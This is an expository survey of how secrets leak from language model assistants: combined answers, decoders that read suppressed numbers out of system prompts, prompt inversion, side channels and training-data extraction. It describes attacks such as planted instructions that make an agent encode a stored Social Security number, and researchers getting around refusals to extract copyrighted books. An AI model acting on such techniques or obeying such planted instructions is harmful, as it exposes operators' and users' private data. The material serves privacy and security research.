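
### Whose priors, and whose questions

Like Angerona's, this guarantee covers only the attackers that someone thought to model. If the company lists only people like the receptionist, the assistant will give out the archive date ten times as often as it should when someone like the electrician is also present. The provider of a public model is even less likely to know what its users know.

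*Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) assumes only that the attacker's uncertainty is at least some stated amount, so it doesn't need a list of priors. The receptionist starts with 9.1 nats of uncertainty about the archive code and the electrician with 6.5, so a minimum of 6 nats would cover both, even if nobody at the company had thought of the habit. It would not cover someone who was certain of the habit, who starts with 5.9. A lower minimum would cover her too, but the company would then have to withhold even more answers.

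The company could instead try to remove the clue by no longer telling staff when the lobby code changed. But the same conclusion may follow from other facts. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), which is about inferring private facts from public records, points out that the defender has to remove at least one item from every set that is enough to support the conclusion. If staff also know the garage code and when it changed, they can still reach the conclusion without the lobby date.

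The number k causes a similar problem. Suppose the receptionist asks about the lobby, a colleague asks about the archive, and they share the answers. A limit on questions per account won't detect this, because each account has asked only one innocuous question. *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), from Aalto University's security group Aalto SSG, makes a related criticism of research that models attackers as independent when real ones often cooperate.

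Glukhov and colleagues' bound still applies if k includes everyone's questions, but the limit on each answer becomes very strict. If 500 employees ask 20 questions each, k is 10,000. Even with D at zero, a total limit of 0.05 nats leaves 0.000005 nats per answer, so the assistant could give the archive date only about once in 100,000 requests. The company would do better to keep one shared history for all low-privilege accounts and refuse answers that complete a dangerous combination. But then one employee's questions can lead the assistant to refuse another's, and the company has to recognise the combination.

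Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* that language models, without extra help, have difficulty recognising when permitted answers can be combined to reveal a sensitive fact. They divided invented records among several assistants so that none held enough to infer the fact, and gave an attacking model a correct plan for combining the assistants' answers. Assistants that considered only their own records kept the fact from the attacker in 31% of cases with Qwen3-32B, 34% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% with GPT-5. When the assistants shared their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, the rates rose to 87%, 90% and 88%. The success rate for harmless requests that also needed several answers stayed between 66% and 70%.

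The veto may explain more of this improvement than the shared history does. When a Qwen assistant polled itself several times and refused if any vote went against answering, it protected the fact in 97% of cases, but only 57% of harmless requests succeeded. Patil and colleagues also paired each harmful request with a harmless one, and the assistants with shared histories handled both correctly only 53% to 62% of the time.

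### Bits leaked per query

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) asked how many queries an attacker needs if each answer leaks only a little. Let I be the mutual information, in bits, between what the attacker observes after one query and the target she wants to infer. The observation includes refusals. As *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) points out, a model may word a refusal differently depending on whether it can't share something or doesn't know it.

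Kaneko and Baldwin's main claim is that an attacker who accepts an error rate e needs at least log₂(1/e) / I queries. This isn't true in general. If the secret is a single yes or no and the assistant answers truthfully, one query leaks 1 bit and settles the matter, yet for an error rate of 1% the formula requires seven. The paper also contains a sound version, for a secret with K equally likely values and answers that are independent once the secret is fixed:

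number of queries ≥ ((1 − e) log₂ K − 1) / I

The attacker needs most of the log₂ K bits that identify the secret, and each answer supplies at most I of them. For a random door code and an error rate of 10%, the formula's numerator is about 11 bits. She therefore needs at least 1,100 answers if each leaks 0.01 bits, and at least 110 if each leaks 0.1 bits. The independence condition matters here as much as it did for D. The note and the visitor count are enough together, but each leaks 0 bits on its own, so the formula would wrongly imply that no number of answers is enough.

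Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 4. They tried to extract system prompts, harmful output, or text that they had made a model forget. In some attacks, each query was adapted to the previous replies, while others only reworded a fixed request. Depending on the test, the attacker could see the answer alone or the answer with the model's written reasoning, its token probabilities, or both.

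For the adaptive attacks, the number of queries was close to inversely proportional to the estimated leakage, so doubling the leakage roughly halved the queries. On a graph with logarithmic axes, exact inverse proportionality would give a slope of −1, and the seven models' slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03. Attacks that only reworded a request didn't show this pattern, with slopes from −0.32 to 0.26, because they made no use of what the replies revealed. Making the models' sampling less random reduced the leakage and increased the number of queries.

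Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and the full reasoning text to a few dozen. Elsewhere in the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin say that exposing both cuts the number of queries by roughly a factor of ten, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A provider that shows users the model's reasoning should still expect attacks to take far fewer queries, and a previously adequate query limit may be too high.

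These figures don't measure how safe the company's door code is. In the experiments, the target was whether an attack had succeeded, so *I* measures how much an observation reveals about success. Success is either yes or no, so *I* is at most 1 bit. The door code is a different target, with 13.3 bits. For system prompts, an attack succeeded if it recovered text at least 80% similar to the original by a measure of word overlap. The recital with the wrong code would pass this test, while the code alone would fail it.

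The query counts are also averages over many prompts, and an attacker may get a particular prompt on the first attempt. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leakage with trained networks, which can underestimate it but, apart from sampling error, don't overestimate it. If the true leakage is higher, the minimum number of queries is lower than the formula gives.

To apply the sound formula to the archive, the company would have to make the code itself the target and estimate how much each answer reveals about it. Even then, the result would cover only attackers who want to be right most of the time. An employee might settle for a 7% chance of opening the door, which is 700 times better than a blind guess. At that success rate the numerator is negative, so the formula sets no minimum number of queries.

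## Secrets decoded from ordinary answers

The contractor who collects the archive assistant's answers can infer the code from them if they vary even slightly with the code and he knows how they vary. He can learn how they vary before he asks the company's assistant any questions, because he can rent the same model the company rents.

### The predicate inference game

Fairoze and colleagues describe this kind of attack as a game. A challenger picks a context at random and gives it to the model. The attacker sends k prompts from an allowed set, receives one sampled reply to each, and guesses whether a given predicate is true of the context. A predicate is a yes/no property, such as "the code starts with a 7".

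The attacker works in two phases. In the estimation phase, before the game begins, he writes contexts of his own with secrets of his own choosing, so he knows the correct answer for each. He sends prompts to the public model, records the replies, and uses them to estimate P(r | p, b), the probability that the model gives reply r to prompt p when the correct answer is b. In the guessing phase he sends k prompts to the victim's assistant and picks whichever b makes the replies he received most probable:

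guess = the b that maximises P(r₁ | p₁, b) × P(r₂ | p₂, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b)

Counting the word "unfortunately" in refusals is a simple case of this rule, but an attacker using the general rule doesn't have to think of the word himself. Fairoze and colleagues call this attacker optimal, which is true if yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the replies are independent once the answer is fixed. Nobody can tabulate the probability of every possible reply, so in the experiments a decoder estimates it. Most of the decoders are small language models trained on replies from the estimation phase to predict each digit of a secret.

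The attacker sends the thousands of queries needed for the estimation phase to the public model, where only the model's provider can see them. The victim company receives only a few ordinary requests. A trained decoder also works against any other operator whose assistant uses the same model to hold the same kind of secret. At list prices from August 2026, collecting the replies for two-digit secrets cost between about $3 and $523, depending on the model. For four-digit secrets and the most elaborate method, it cost $119 to $11,441.

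### Eight models with a number to protect

Fairoze and colleagues tested eight proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The system prompt contained a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number and an instruction never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. They then gave the models 18 kinds of harmless task, including lists of random numbers, invented tables, recipes, quizzes and short pieces of writing. For each model and length of secret, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies per secret and task. They trained the decoders on most of the secrets and scored them on a held-out tenth.

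They also asked each of the eight models for its secret directly, using five prompts for each of four secrets. None of the 160 replies revealed the secret. Twenty replies per model are too few to rule out an occasional disclosure, but a tester who only read the replies would have passed all eight models.

The decoders did much better. They recovered every held-back two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, where a blind guess is right once in 10,000 times, they recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% of the time from Gemini. The Opus rate rose from 44% to 82% when the researchers let each request depend on the digits they had already guessed, but the same change didn't help with Gemini. With eight digits, the best result was from Gemini, where the decoders recovered 41% of the individual digits, compared with 10% by chance.

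According to the paper, decoders never beat chance on Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano when secrets had four or more digits, although they recovered single-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast 99% of the time. The paper isn't entirely consistent, because in its results for the first digit of eight-digit secrets, decoders scored above 30% on Grok 4.1 Fast and every other model except GPT-5.4 nano.

Each of these figures is the best result for that model and secret length across combinations of task, decoder and number of replies, and the best of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. Picking the best score can't raise accuracy from the chance rate of one in 10,000 to 82%, and decoders trained on shuffled secrets gained almost nothing. At two digits, every secret in the test had also occurred in training, with different replies. This seems fair, since a real attacker can practise on all one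 hundred values. At four digits, only five of the 98 values in the test had occurred in training.

The kind of request mattered far more. Tasks that asked for many numbers of the same length as the secret leaked by far the most, while open-ended writing and conversation leaked almost nothing. The contractor therefore probably couldn't work out a four-digit code from his collection of answers about meetings and travel. He would do better to ask for a page of made-up order numbers, which an employee might well want for a legitimate reason.

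### The missing number

A model instructed to protect a value avoids printing it, even in places where it would be meaningless, which Fairoze and colleagues call suppression. A list of random numbers from the model can therefore reveal a secret number by omitting it.

Suppose for simplicity that the archive code has two digits. When someone asks for random two-digit numbers, the assistant picks each one uniformly from the 99 other values and never prints the code. The attacker keeps a list of the values he hasn't seen yet and guesses one of them at random. After n numbers, each harmless value is still missing with probability

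(98/99)ⁿ

If U harmless values are missing, the attacker has U + 1 candidates, so his guess is right with probability 1/(U + 1). After 100 numbers, about 36 harmless values are missing on average, and he succeeds about 3% of the time. After 500 numbers, the average is 0.6, and he succeeds about 75% of the time. After 1,000 numbers, which takes 50 replies at 20 numbers each, he succeeds 99.8% of the time. For a four-digit code, he would need about 97,000 order numbers to reach 75%, which is manageable with a script.

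A search of these replies for the code would find nothing. The more thoroughly the assistant avoids the code, the better it does on such a search, but the sooner the attacker finds the gap this leaves. An output filter that discards any reply containing the code and has the model write another would create the same gap, even if the model didn't suppress anything. When MiMo-V2.6-Pro left one string out of a list it was repeating, the gap was visible in a single reply.

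Real models differ from this idealised one. Fairoze and colleagues measure suppression as

1 − (how often the model prints the secret) / (how often it would by chance)

which is 1 if the secret never appears and 0 if it appears as often as any number would in a uniform draw. For two-digit secrets, Opus scored 0.63, so it still printed the protected number about 37% as often as chance. Models also don't pick numbers uniformly. A decoder trained on a particular model can presumably make use of its habits, because a number that the model usually favours is conspicuous by its absence after a few replies, while a number that it rarely prints is not.

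The results for long secrets also show that the model was doing more than avoiding one exact value. A decoder identified the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit secrets every time. If the model had avoided just one of the 100 million eight-digit numbers, the first digits in its lists would hardly have changed. Perhaps the secret made it avoid other numbers that begin the same way.

### Evidence for suppression

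The most direct evidence comes from contexts that contained several numbers. Fairoze and colleagues placed other numbers of the same length next to the protected one and checked which of them a decoder could recover. With two-digit numbers, where chance is 1%, the decoder recovered Gemini 3.1 Pro's protected number between 54% and 62% of the time and the unprotected numbers less than 0.5% of the time. So the decoder wasn't just picking up any number in the context.

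In the same experiment, recovery depended heavily on the surrounding text. When the protected number was a line in a memory file, among a biography full of other numbers, recovery fell from 49% to about chance for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 3% for Opus. Recovery of four-digit numbers never exceeded 2.3% for any model, even in the simplest context. That is over 200 times chance, but far below 82%.

Across the eight models, the ones that suppressed more also leaked more. The rank correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models identically. But eight models is a small sample, and the correlation comes mainly from the contrast between leaky and resistant models, so any other difference between those two groups might produce the same correlation. Among the three models that Fairoze and colleagues class as leaky in this comparison, the correlation falls to 0.50, and three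 models are too few for that figure to be evidence of a relationship. Opus suppressed slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more.

Changing the instruction is a better test because the model stays the same. The researchers trained a decoder on replies written under their standard instruction, then applied it without retraining to replies written under other instructions. The table shows the share of digits in two-digit secrets that the decoder guessed correctly, where chance is 10%.

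| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One-line instruction | Line in a memory file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, the most forceful instruction to protect the number made it easiest to recover. The low figures could be partly due to the decoder being poorly suited to replies written under a different instruction, in which case another decoder would have found more. This can't explain the high figures, since the decoder did better on the formal policy than on the instruction it was trained with. Opus almost stopped suppressing the number under the casual wordings, while Gemini suppressed it almost completely under all of them. Each figure rests on only ten held-back secrets, so the percentages are rough.

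A brief, relaxed instruction might make the code harder to decode from the archive assistant's ordinary answers, but it may also make the model more willing to give the code to anyone who asks. The company would have to test for both effects.

The evidence on training is more ambiguous. Fairoze and colleagues examined four successive training stages of OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret, which is 6.64 bits if nothing leaks, fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 bits after the last stage. Later training therefore increased the leak, but the base model already leaked more than half of the 6.64 bits. Fairoze and colleagues also propose that more capable models leak more, based partly on a correlation between a model's rank on a public leaderboard and how repetitive its digits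 are. That correlation becomes statistically insignificant if either of two particular models is removed.

If suppression is the cause, one remedy, suggested by Fairoze and colleagues, is to train the model so that protected numbers appear in its output as often as any others. An archive assistant trained this way would print the real door code about once in every 10,000 random four-digit numbers. If the code were 4821, a search for it would flag those replies as literal disclosures, but a reader would learn nothing about the code from them, because the assistant would print 4821 just as often if the code were 7314. For secrets made of ordinary language, nobody can list all the possible values, so it is unclear what the model should be trained to do.

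### Replies without numbers

Fairoze and colleagues also tested requests from real users. They took 178 from a public collection of conversations, gave six of the models a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. For Opus, a decoder that used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text, identified the secret in 61% of 80 test cases, compared with 10% expected by chance. Embeddings did not help with GPT-5.4, but a decoder that used the length of the replies was right 41% of the time.

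Replies to ordinary requests can leak a little information about a secret number even when they contain no numbers, and the signal differs between models. A single digit is little information, though, and open-ended tasks showed no detectable leakage of two-digit secrets.

A more realistic secret is what an assistant remembers about its user. The researchers put 15 randomly selected memories from one invented person's profile in Opus's context and had it do routine tasks such as writing an email. A trained classifier then predicted whether a given memory had been in the context. Its advantage, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, was 0.319. A second language model that read the replies for explicit mentions of the memory achieved 0.058.

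In one example, Opus wrote an email explaining changes in the person's productivity at work. The email mentioned four days of leave for a court case, so both methods could detect that this memory had been in the context. Only the classifier detected a memory about having read two books on adoption, which the email never mentioned.

The comparison somewhat overstates the classifier's advantage, because the classifier raised far more false alarms than the reading model did. When the researchers adjusted it to match the reading model's false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the memories that were present, against 8.2% for the reading model. They also tested only one profile. To build training examples for an attack on a stranger, someone would need to know roughly what the stranger's memories might be. The classifier also determines only whether a memory was in the context. Drawing on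 the theory of contextual integrity, Fairoze and colleagues count that as a leak in itself, because a memory unrelated to a task should not influence the result.

In another experiment, the attacker could plant instructions that made a personal agent encode a stored Social Security number in its replies. The attacker recovered all nine digits in more than half of 140 trials, on two models that never gave the number when asked for it.

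### What the decoder needs to know

The attack on digits depends on four assumptions, and the archive door code happens to satisfy all of them.

The attacker has to know which model the assistant uses, though a wrong guess doesn't always make the attack fail. A decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro still extracted a good part of the secret from Opus's replies. The attacker also has to know how long the secret is, because a decoder that outputs four digits can't recover a five-digit number. Anyone who has used the archive keypad knows the length.

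The system prompt has to single out a particular value for protection, as the archive prompt does with the door code. According to Fairoze and colleagues, a general instruction to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid, so the decoder has nothing to detect. Finally, the secret must come from a known and finite set of values, such as the possible door codes, which rules out secrets like the reason for a colleague's dismissal.

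The numbers in the experiments were also uniformly random. A real code often follows a pattern, such as a date, which could help an attacker or mislead a decoder trained on random numbers. An attacker who suspects that the code is a date can train the decoder on dates and has only 366 values to tell apart.

### Stories about a secret word

Some secrets leak without any training. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked it for a short story on any subject. A second model then read two stories, each written by a model given a different secret word, and had to pick the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

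The secret word never appeared in a story, yet the reader was right 79% of the time for Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Grok 4. The clues were often obvious. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. With up to 20 guesses and no options to choose from, the reader named the word for 14 of 30 stories by Opus.

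For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reader was right only 42% and 45% of the time. Accuracy below 50% can still be informative, because someone who knows the reader tends to be wrong can choose the other story. The effect was much larger when Holtzman and West told the models to avoid any theme associated with the word. The reader's accuracy fell to 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4, so reversing its answers would make it right 75% and 91% of the time. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at ninety miles an hour, again revealing the secret by avoiding it so conspicuously.

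This stronger instruction did protect the word better when readers had to name it without options. They succeeded for 2 of 210 stories, compared with 45 of 210 under the ordinary instruction. Telling two known secrets apart is again easier, so which result matters depends on whether the attacker already has a short list of possible secrets.

The number of trials makes these results look firmer than they are. The 420 comparisons per model come from 15 stories, which form 105 pairs, each judged in both orders and for both words. One unusually revealing story therefore affects 56 comparisons, but the paper's significance tests treat all the comparisons as independent. Holtzman and West repeated the test with two other sets of words, which gives the results some support. Each of the five models in that comparison stayed on the same side of 50%, although the four that scored above 50% reached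 only 60% to 70% with words sampled from a frequency list.

Accuracy also depended on the task. It was close to 50% when the models wrote short jokes, because several models told the same joke whatever the secret was. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Jokes of several paragraphs did leak the secret for most models, because longer jokes give a model more choices to make.

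Secrecy instructions had different effects in the two studies. In the story test, the instruction not to reveal the word usually reduced the leak. Without it, the reader was right at least 97% of the time for four of the five main models. In the number test, more emphatic instructions increased the leak for Opus and GPT-5.4. Both results make sense if a secret in the context draws the output towards it and an instruction pushes the output away. Some wording might make the two effects cancel, but neither study found one that does so reliably. Holtzman and West had some success with telling the model to concentrate on a decoy word. For Llama 4, the reader's accuracy on the real secret dropped to 51%, and the decoy leaked instead.

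### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

In these experiments, the attacker guesses a value to fill a slot. Other researchers have tried to reconstruct an entire hidden prompt from the answers it produces, a task they call language model inversion.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model to reconstruct a prompt from up to 64 answers. Their attacker never asks for the prompt and sends only questions that a normal user might send. On short prompts to a Llama 2 chat model, the attack recovered 21% of them word for word. The average embedding similarity between real and reconstructed prompts was 96.7 out of 100, so most of the other reconstructions were at least close in subject. The hidden text in this test was the user's own question, which is much easier to guess from the answers than background instructions are.

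An attacker can recover many more prompts by also seeing the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. The model computes these from an internal list of a few thousand numbers, so a few thousand probabilities contain all the information in the full set of over 100,000. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this information from many successive tokens to recover 51% of the prompts exactly on the same kind of test. One token's probabilities weren't enough because some parts of a prompt affect the answer only later on.

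System prompts are harder to recover. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct each prompt from the text of eight answers, with full access to the model's weights. They recovered only 0.4% of system prompts exactly (two out of 500), but GPT-4o judged 94.2% of the reconstructions to be similar to the originals. GPT-3.5 had written the prompts from short descriptions of public chatbots, so they may be more predictable than a real company's. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) state that no existing method can reliably recover a model's input from its output text or its token scores alone. Their own method needs access to the weights and recovers natural text of up to 17 tokens.

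An inversion attack on the archive assistant would probably reveal that it answers staff questions about opening hours and loans. A judge might call the reconstruction similar to the original, but the door code would be missing or invented, because answers about opening hours contain almost no information about the digits.

An attacker who targets a commercial product may only want something that behaves similarly. In *Daydreaming*, Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) attacked hidden "skills", bundles of instructions, data and small programs that a company adds to an agent and sells access to. The attacker pays for about 32 ordinary tasks, chosen so that different possible skills would produce different results, and then builds a substitute. Depending on the model behind the service, the substitute recovered between 36% and 87% of the improvement that the real skill brings.

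Tsai and colleagues also prove that no attacker of this kind can be sure of recovering the original text. If two skills behave identically on every task, an attacker who considers them equally likely can't pick the right one more than half the time. The part in which the skills differ therefore satisfies noninterference. This protects a comment that has no effect on the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't cover a rule that makes the product valuable, because such a rule has to affect what customers see.

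The same reasoning applies to personal information, since a personalised assistant is useful only if it acts on what it knows about its user. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied agents that deal with outsiders on a user's behalf. Suppose an outsider asks such an agent to suggest a restaurant, says nothing about diet, and gets only vegetarian suggestions. If the agent also orders vegetarian catering for a meeting, the outsider has good reason to think the user is vegetarian. Their attack automates this inference. It forms guesses about the user from choices that a request left open, then picks further requests for which the agent's responses would contradict wrong guesses.

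Unlike the contractor, this outsider doesn't need to know the model or train a decoder, because the evidence is in plain language. There is also no obvious way to remove this evidence. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that the most effective defence against an outsider's inferences also made the agent worse at personalised tasks.

An attacker who has reconstructed a prompt can check it by comparing its outputs with the original's. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a comparison works between two deployments, to help companies find out whether a competitor had copied their prompt. On average, the choice of system prompt explained 24% of the variation in the measured outputs. When both deployments ran on the same model, a single query ranked a copied prompt above an unrelated one 88% of the time, and 25 queries were usually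 enough for a reliable verdict. The method works less well with short answers. On one classification task, adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced its accuracy almost to chance.

### Signals outside the text

An attacker who can't read an encrypted reply may still infer what it says from the size of the messages that carry it. Many assistants send each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not its length, so someone watching the network can work out how many characters each token has. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained language models to turn these sequences of lengths back into sentences. They accurately reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. The attack worked on services from OpenAI and Microsoft at the time, but it only works if the provider doesn't pad messages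 to hide their length.

Here the attacker is an eavesdropper, and the secret is someone else's conversation. If an archivist asked the model for the door code over an unprotected network, the eavesdropper might infer from the token lengths that she had received a code, but probably not which one, since most four-digit codes split into tokens of the same lengths.

Response times can reveal what other people have sent to a model. To save work, a provider may store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for later requests that begin with the same text, so the replies to those requests start sooner. If customers share the store, one can send a guess at the beginning of another's prompt, and a fast reply suggests that the guess was right. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the strength of this signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model,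 the hardware and how busy the system is, so some services with a shared store are more exposed than others.

Giving each customer a separate store removes the timing signal between customers. But according to *Mirage* (2026), a paper on defences against these attacks, it also loses the savings on common templates and shared system prompts, which are the main reason to have a store. *Mirage* proposes a shared store that disguises the timing only when a series of requests looks like an attempt to guess someone's prompt.

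## Training data held in the weights

Suppose the company trains its model further on ten years of staff email, so that the assistant learns how the company writes. In one email, the head archivist gives a colleague her home phone number, 442 7196. The receptionist later asks the assistant how to reach the head archivist at home, and it replies with the right number. The number isn't in the context, so it must have come from the weights.

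If a company's assistant gives a correct desk extension that appears in an email in its training data, it may be leaking that email. But the assistant also gives correct extensions that appear in no email, because every extension at the company is the room number with a 5 in front. It also gives the facilities manager's home number, which he once put on a public web page. A correct answer can come from one memorised record, a general pattern or a public source, and we can't tell which by reading it.

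### Models trained without the record

We could tell if we knew what the assistant would have said without the email. *TRAP* (2026) describes a measure of this, called counterfactual memorisation. For a piece of text x in a record, it is

average P(x) over models trained with the record − average P(x) over models trained without it

where P(x) is the probability that a model produces x. The averages are necessary because training involves random choices, so two models trained on the same data still differ. Both groups of models learn from the same kind of data, so whatever they could learn about x elsewhere cancels out. With invented probabilities, the company might find this:

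| Number in the email | Trained with the email | Trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head archivist's home number | 30% | 0.00001% | 30 points |
| Her desk extension | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| Facilities manager's home number | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Company switchboard | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Without the email, the models would have a one in ten million chance of guessing the archivist's number, so the email accounts for nearly all of the 30%. Deleting it would barely affect the other three numbers.

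Subtracting the probabilities can make a serious leak look small. If the email raised the probability of the home number from one in ten million to one in a thousand, the difference would be only 0.001. But the number would be 10,000 times as likely as before, and an employee who asked a thousand times would have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once.

The result also depends on what the company removes. If forty emails contain the home number, a model trained without one of them still learns it from the other thirty-nine, so each email seems to leak nothing. The company has to remove all forty to see the leak.

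Few companies can afford to train many large models for a test. *TRAP* uses two, each trained on half of the data, but warns that a single pair gives a noisy estimate. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) instead measures what an attacker can get out of the model, because that reflects the risk in deployment more directly. This is reasonable if the question is whether the receptionist can get the archivist's home phone number from the model. To learn whether deleting the email from the training data would have prevented that, the company needs to compare models trained with and without the email.

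### The attacker's goals

An extraction attack succeeds if the model outputs its training text word for word. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. This assumes the attacker already has half of the passage. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) therefore distinguishes three cases for personal data: the attacker has the text immediately before the secret, knows something associated with it (such as the owner's name), or makes only a general request (for phone numbers, say).

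The standard test can also underestimate what a model has memorised. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that it does so significantly in most cases, and that another method sometimes extracted over ten times as many distinct items. The paper also compares models before and after extra training on sensitive documents. On a small set of pathology records, the training reduced the total amount of personal data that came out but increased the number of names. A count taken only after the training would have missed the reduction.

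Some attackers aim only for approximate reproduction, and succeed if the output is similar enough to the original in wording or meaning. Researchers use the same similarity measures here as for system prompts, and the measures have the same problems.

In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. She succeeds if she can tell better than chance. Whether a record was in the training data can itself be a secret. Suppose the company had trained a model on emails to its staff counselling service. Anyone who could show that the training data included an email from the receptionist would learn that she had used the service, even if they learned nothing new about what she wrote.

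Villa and colleagues describe this attack as a distinguishing game like the one for door codes, but using the training data instead of the context. The attacker picks every training record except one, names two candidates for the last, and has to tell from the trained model which one the referee added. No real employee knows every record but one, so a model that is safe against this attacker is also safe against much weaker, more realistic ones.

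Attribute inference is an attempt to learn something about a person, such as where she lives or whether she is ill, from what the model implies. Suppose nearly everyone in the archive department commutes from the same village, and the emails make this obvious. If an employee asks where the head archivist probably lives, the assistant may correctly name the village. A model trained without her emails would have given the same answer, so her emails leaked nothing, even though the employee now probably knows where she lives. A test that counts correct guesses would still count this as a leak of her data.

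### Canary exposure

A tester can avoid training a second model by planting a canary, an invented secret, in the training data. Suppose she picks a four-digit number at random, say 3907, adds the sentence "The spare locker code is 3907" to the emails, and trains the model. She then computes the probability that the model gives to this sentence with each of the ten thousand possible numbers, and ranks them from most to least likely. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2019, defined the canary's exposure as

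log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If 3907 ranks first, its exposure is 13.3 bits, the maximum. If it ranks tenth, its exposure is about 10 bits. Because the tester drew the number at random, a model that had never seen the canary would be equally likely to put it at any rank, and the canary's exposure would average about 1.4 bits. The tester can therefore use the other 9,999 numbers as the baseline, instead of models trained without the record.

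Even with high exposure, the number may rarely appear in the model's output. The number 3907 could rank first with a probability of only one in a thousand. An attacker who can compute probabilities would find it immediately, while one who sees only sampled text would need thousands of answers to notice it.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that the leak measured by canary tests depends heavily on the audit's design, including the text before the secret and what training rewards the model for predicting. In real emails, people quote phone numbers in replies and repeat them in signatures, so a canary planted only once may lead the company to underestimate the leak.

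### Text the model has never seen

For text that is already in the training data, testers can use similar text from outside it as a comparison. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) that a claim of extraction is valid only if the model produces the training text with a higher probability than it gives to comparable text from outside the training data. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in that data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked the continuation.

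With continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages exactly. But it also completed about 1.8% of passages that were not in its training data, because they were predictable, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could be prediction rather than memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, so longer matches are rarer but much better evidence of memorization.

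Cooper and colleagues also give a test for a single piece of text. Let N be the number of unseen passages. The p-value is

(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

The company could apply this to the archivist's number by making up 999 phone numbers that appear in no email. If the model assigns only four of them a probability at least as high as that of 442 7196, the p-value is 5/1,000, which is the chance that a number from outside the training data would rank so high.

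The test works only if the company's invented numbers follow the same patterns as real ones. If most local numbers start with 442 and the invented ones start with any digits, the archivist's number will look memorised because the model knows the local prefix. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the danger with an earlier study that searched for prompts to make a model output a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The study counted finding such a prompt as evidence of memorisation. The same procedure worked on a sentence that a basketball player said in 2026, years after the model's training.

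### Books in commercial models

Long passages leave much less room for doubt. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Their attacker could only send requests and read replies, and started with the first sentence or two of a book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around the refusals. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and came in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

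| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

A model cannot reproduce 9,070 words of a novel just by predicting what usually comes next in English. The attack failed at the first step on a control novel published on 31 July 2025, after training had ended for all four models.

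The table's figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model. The table also shows one of the most successful cases. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, though Claude produced nearly all of three more books. All four models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

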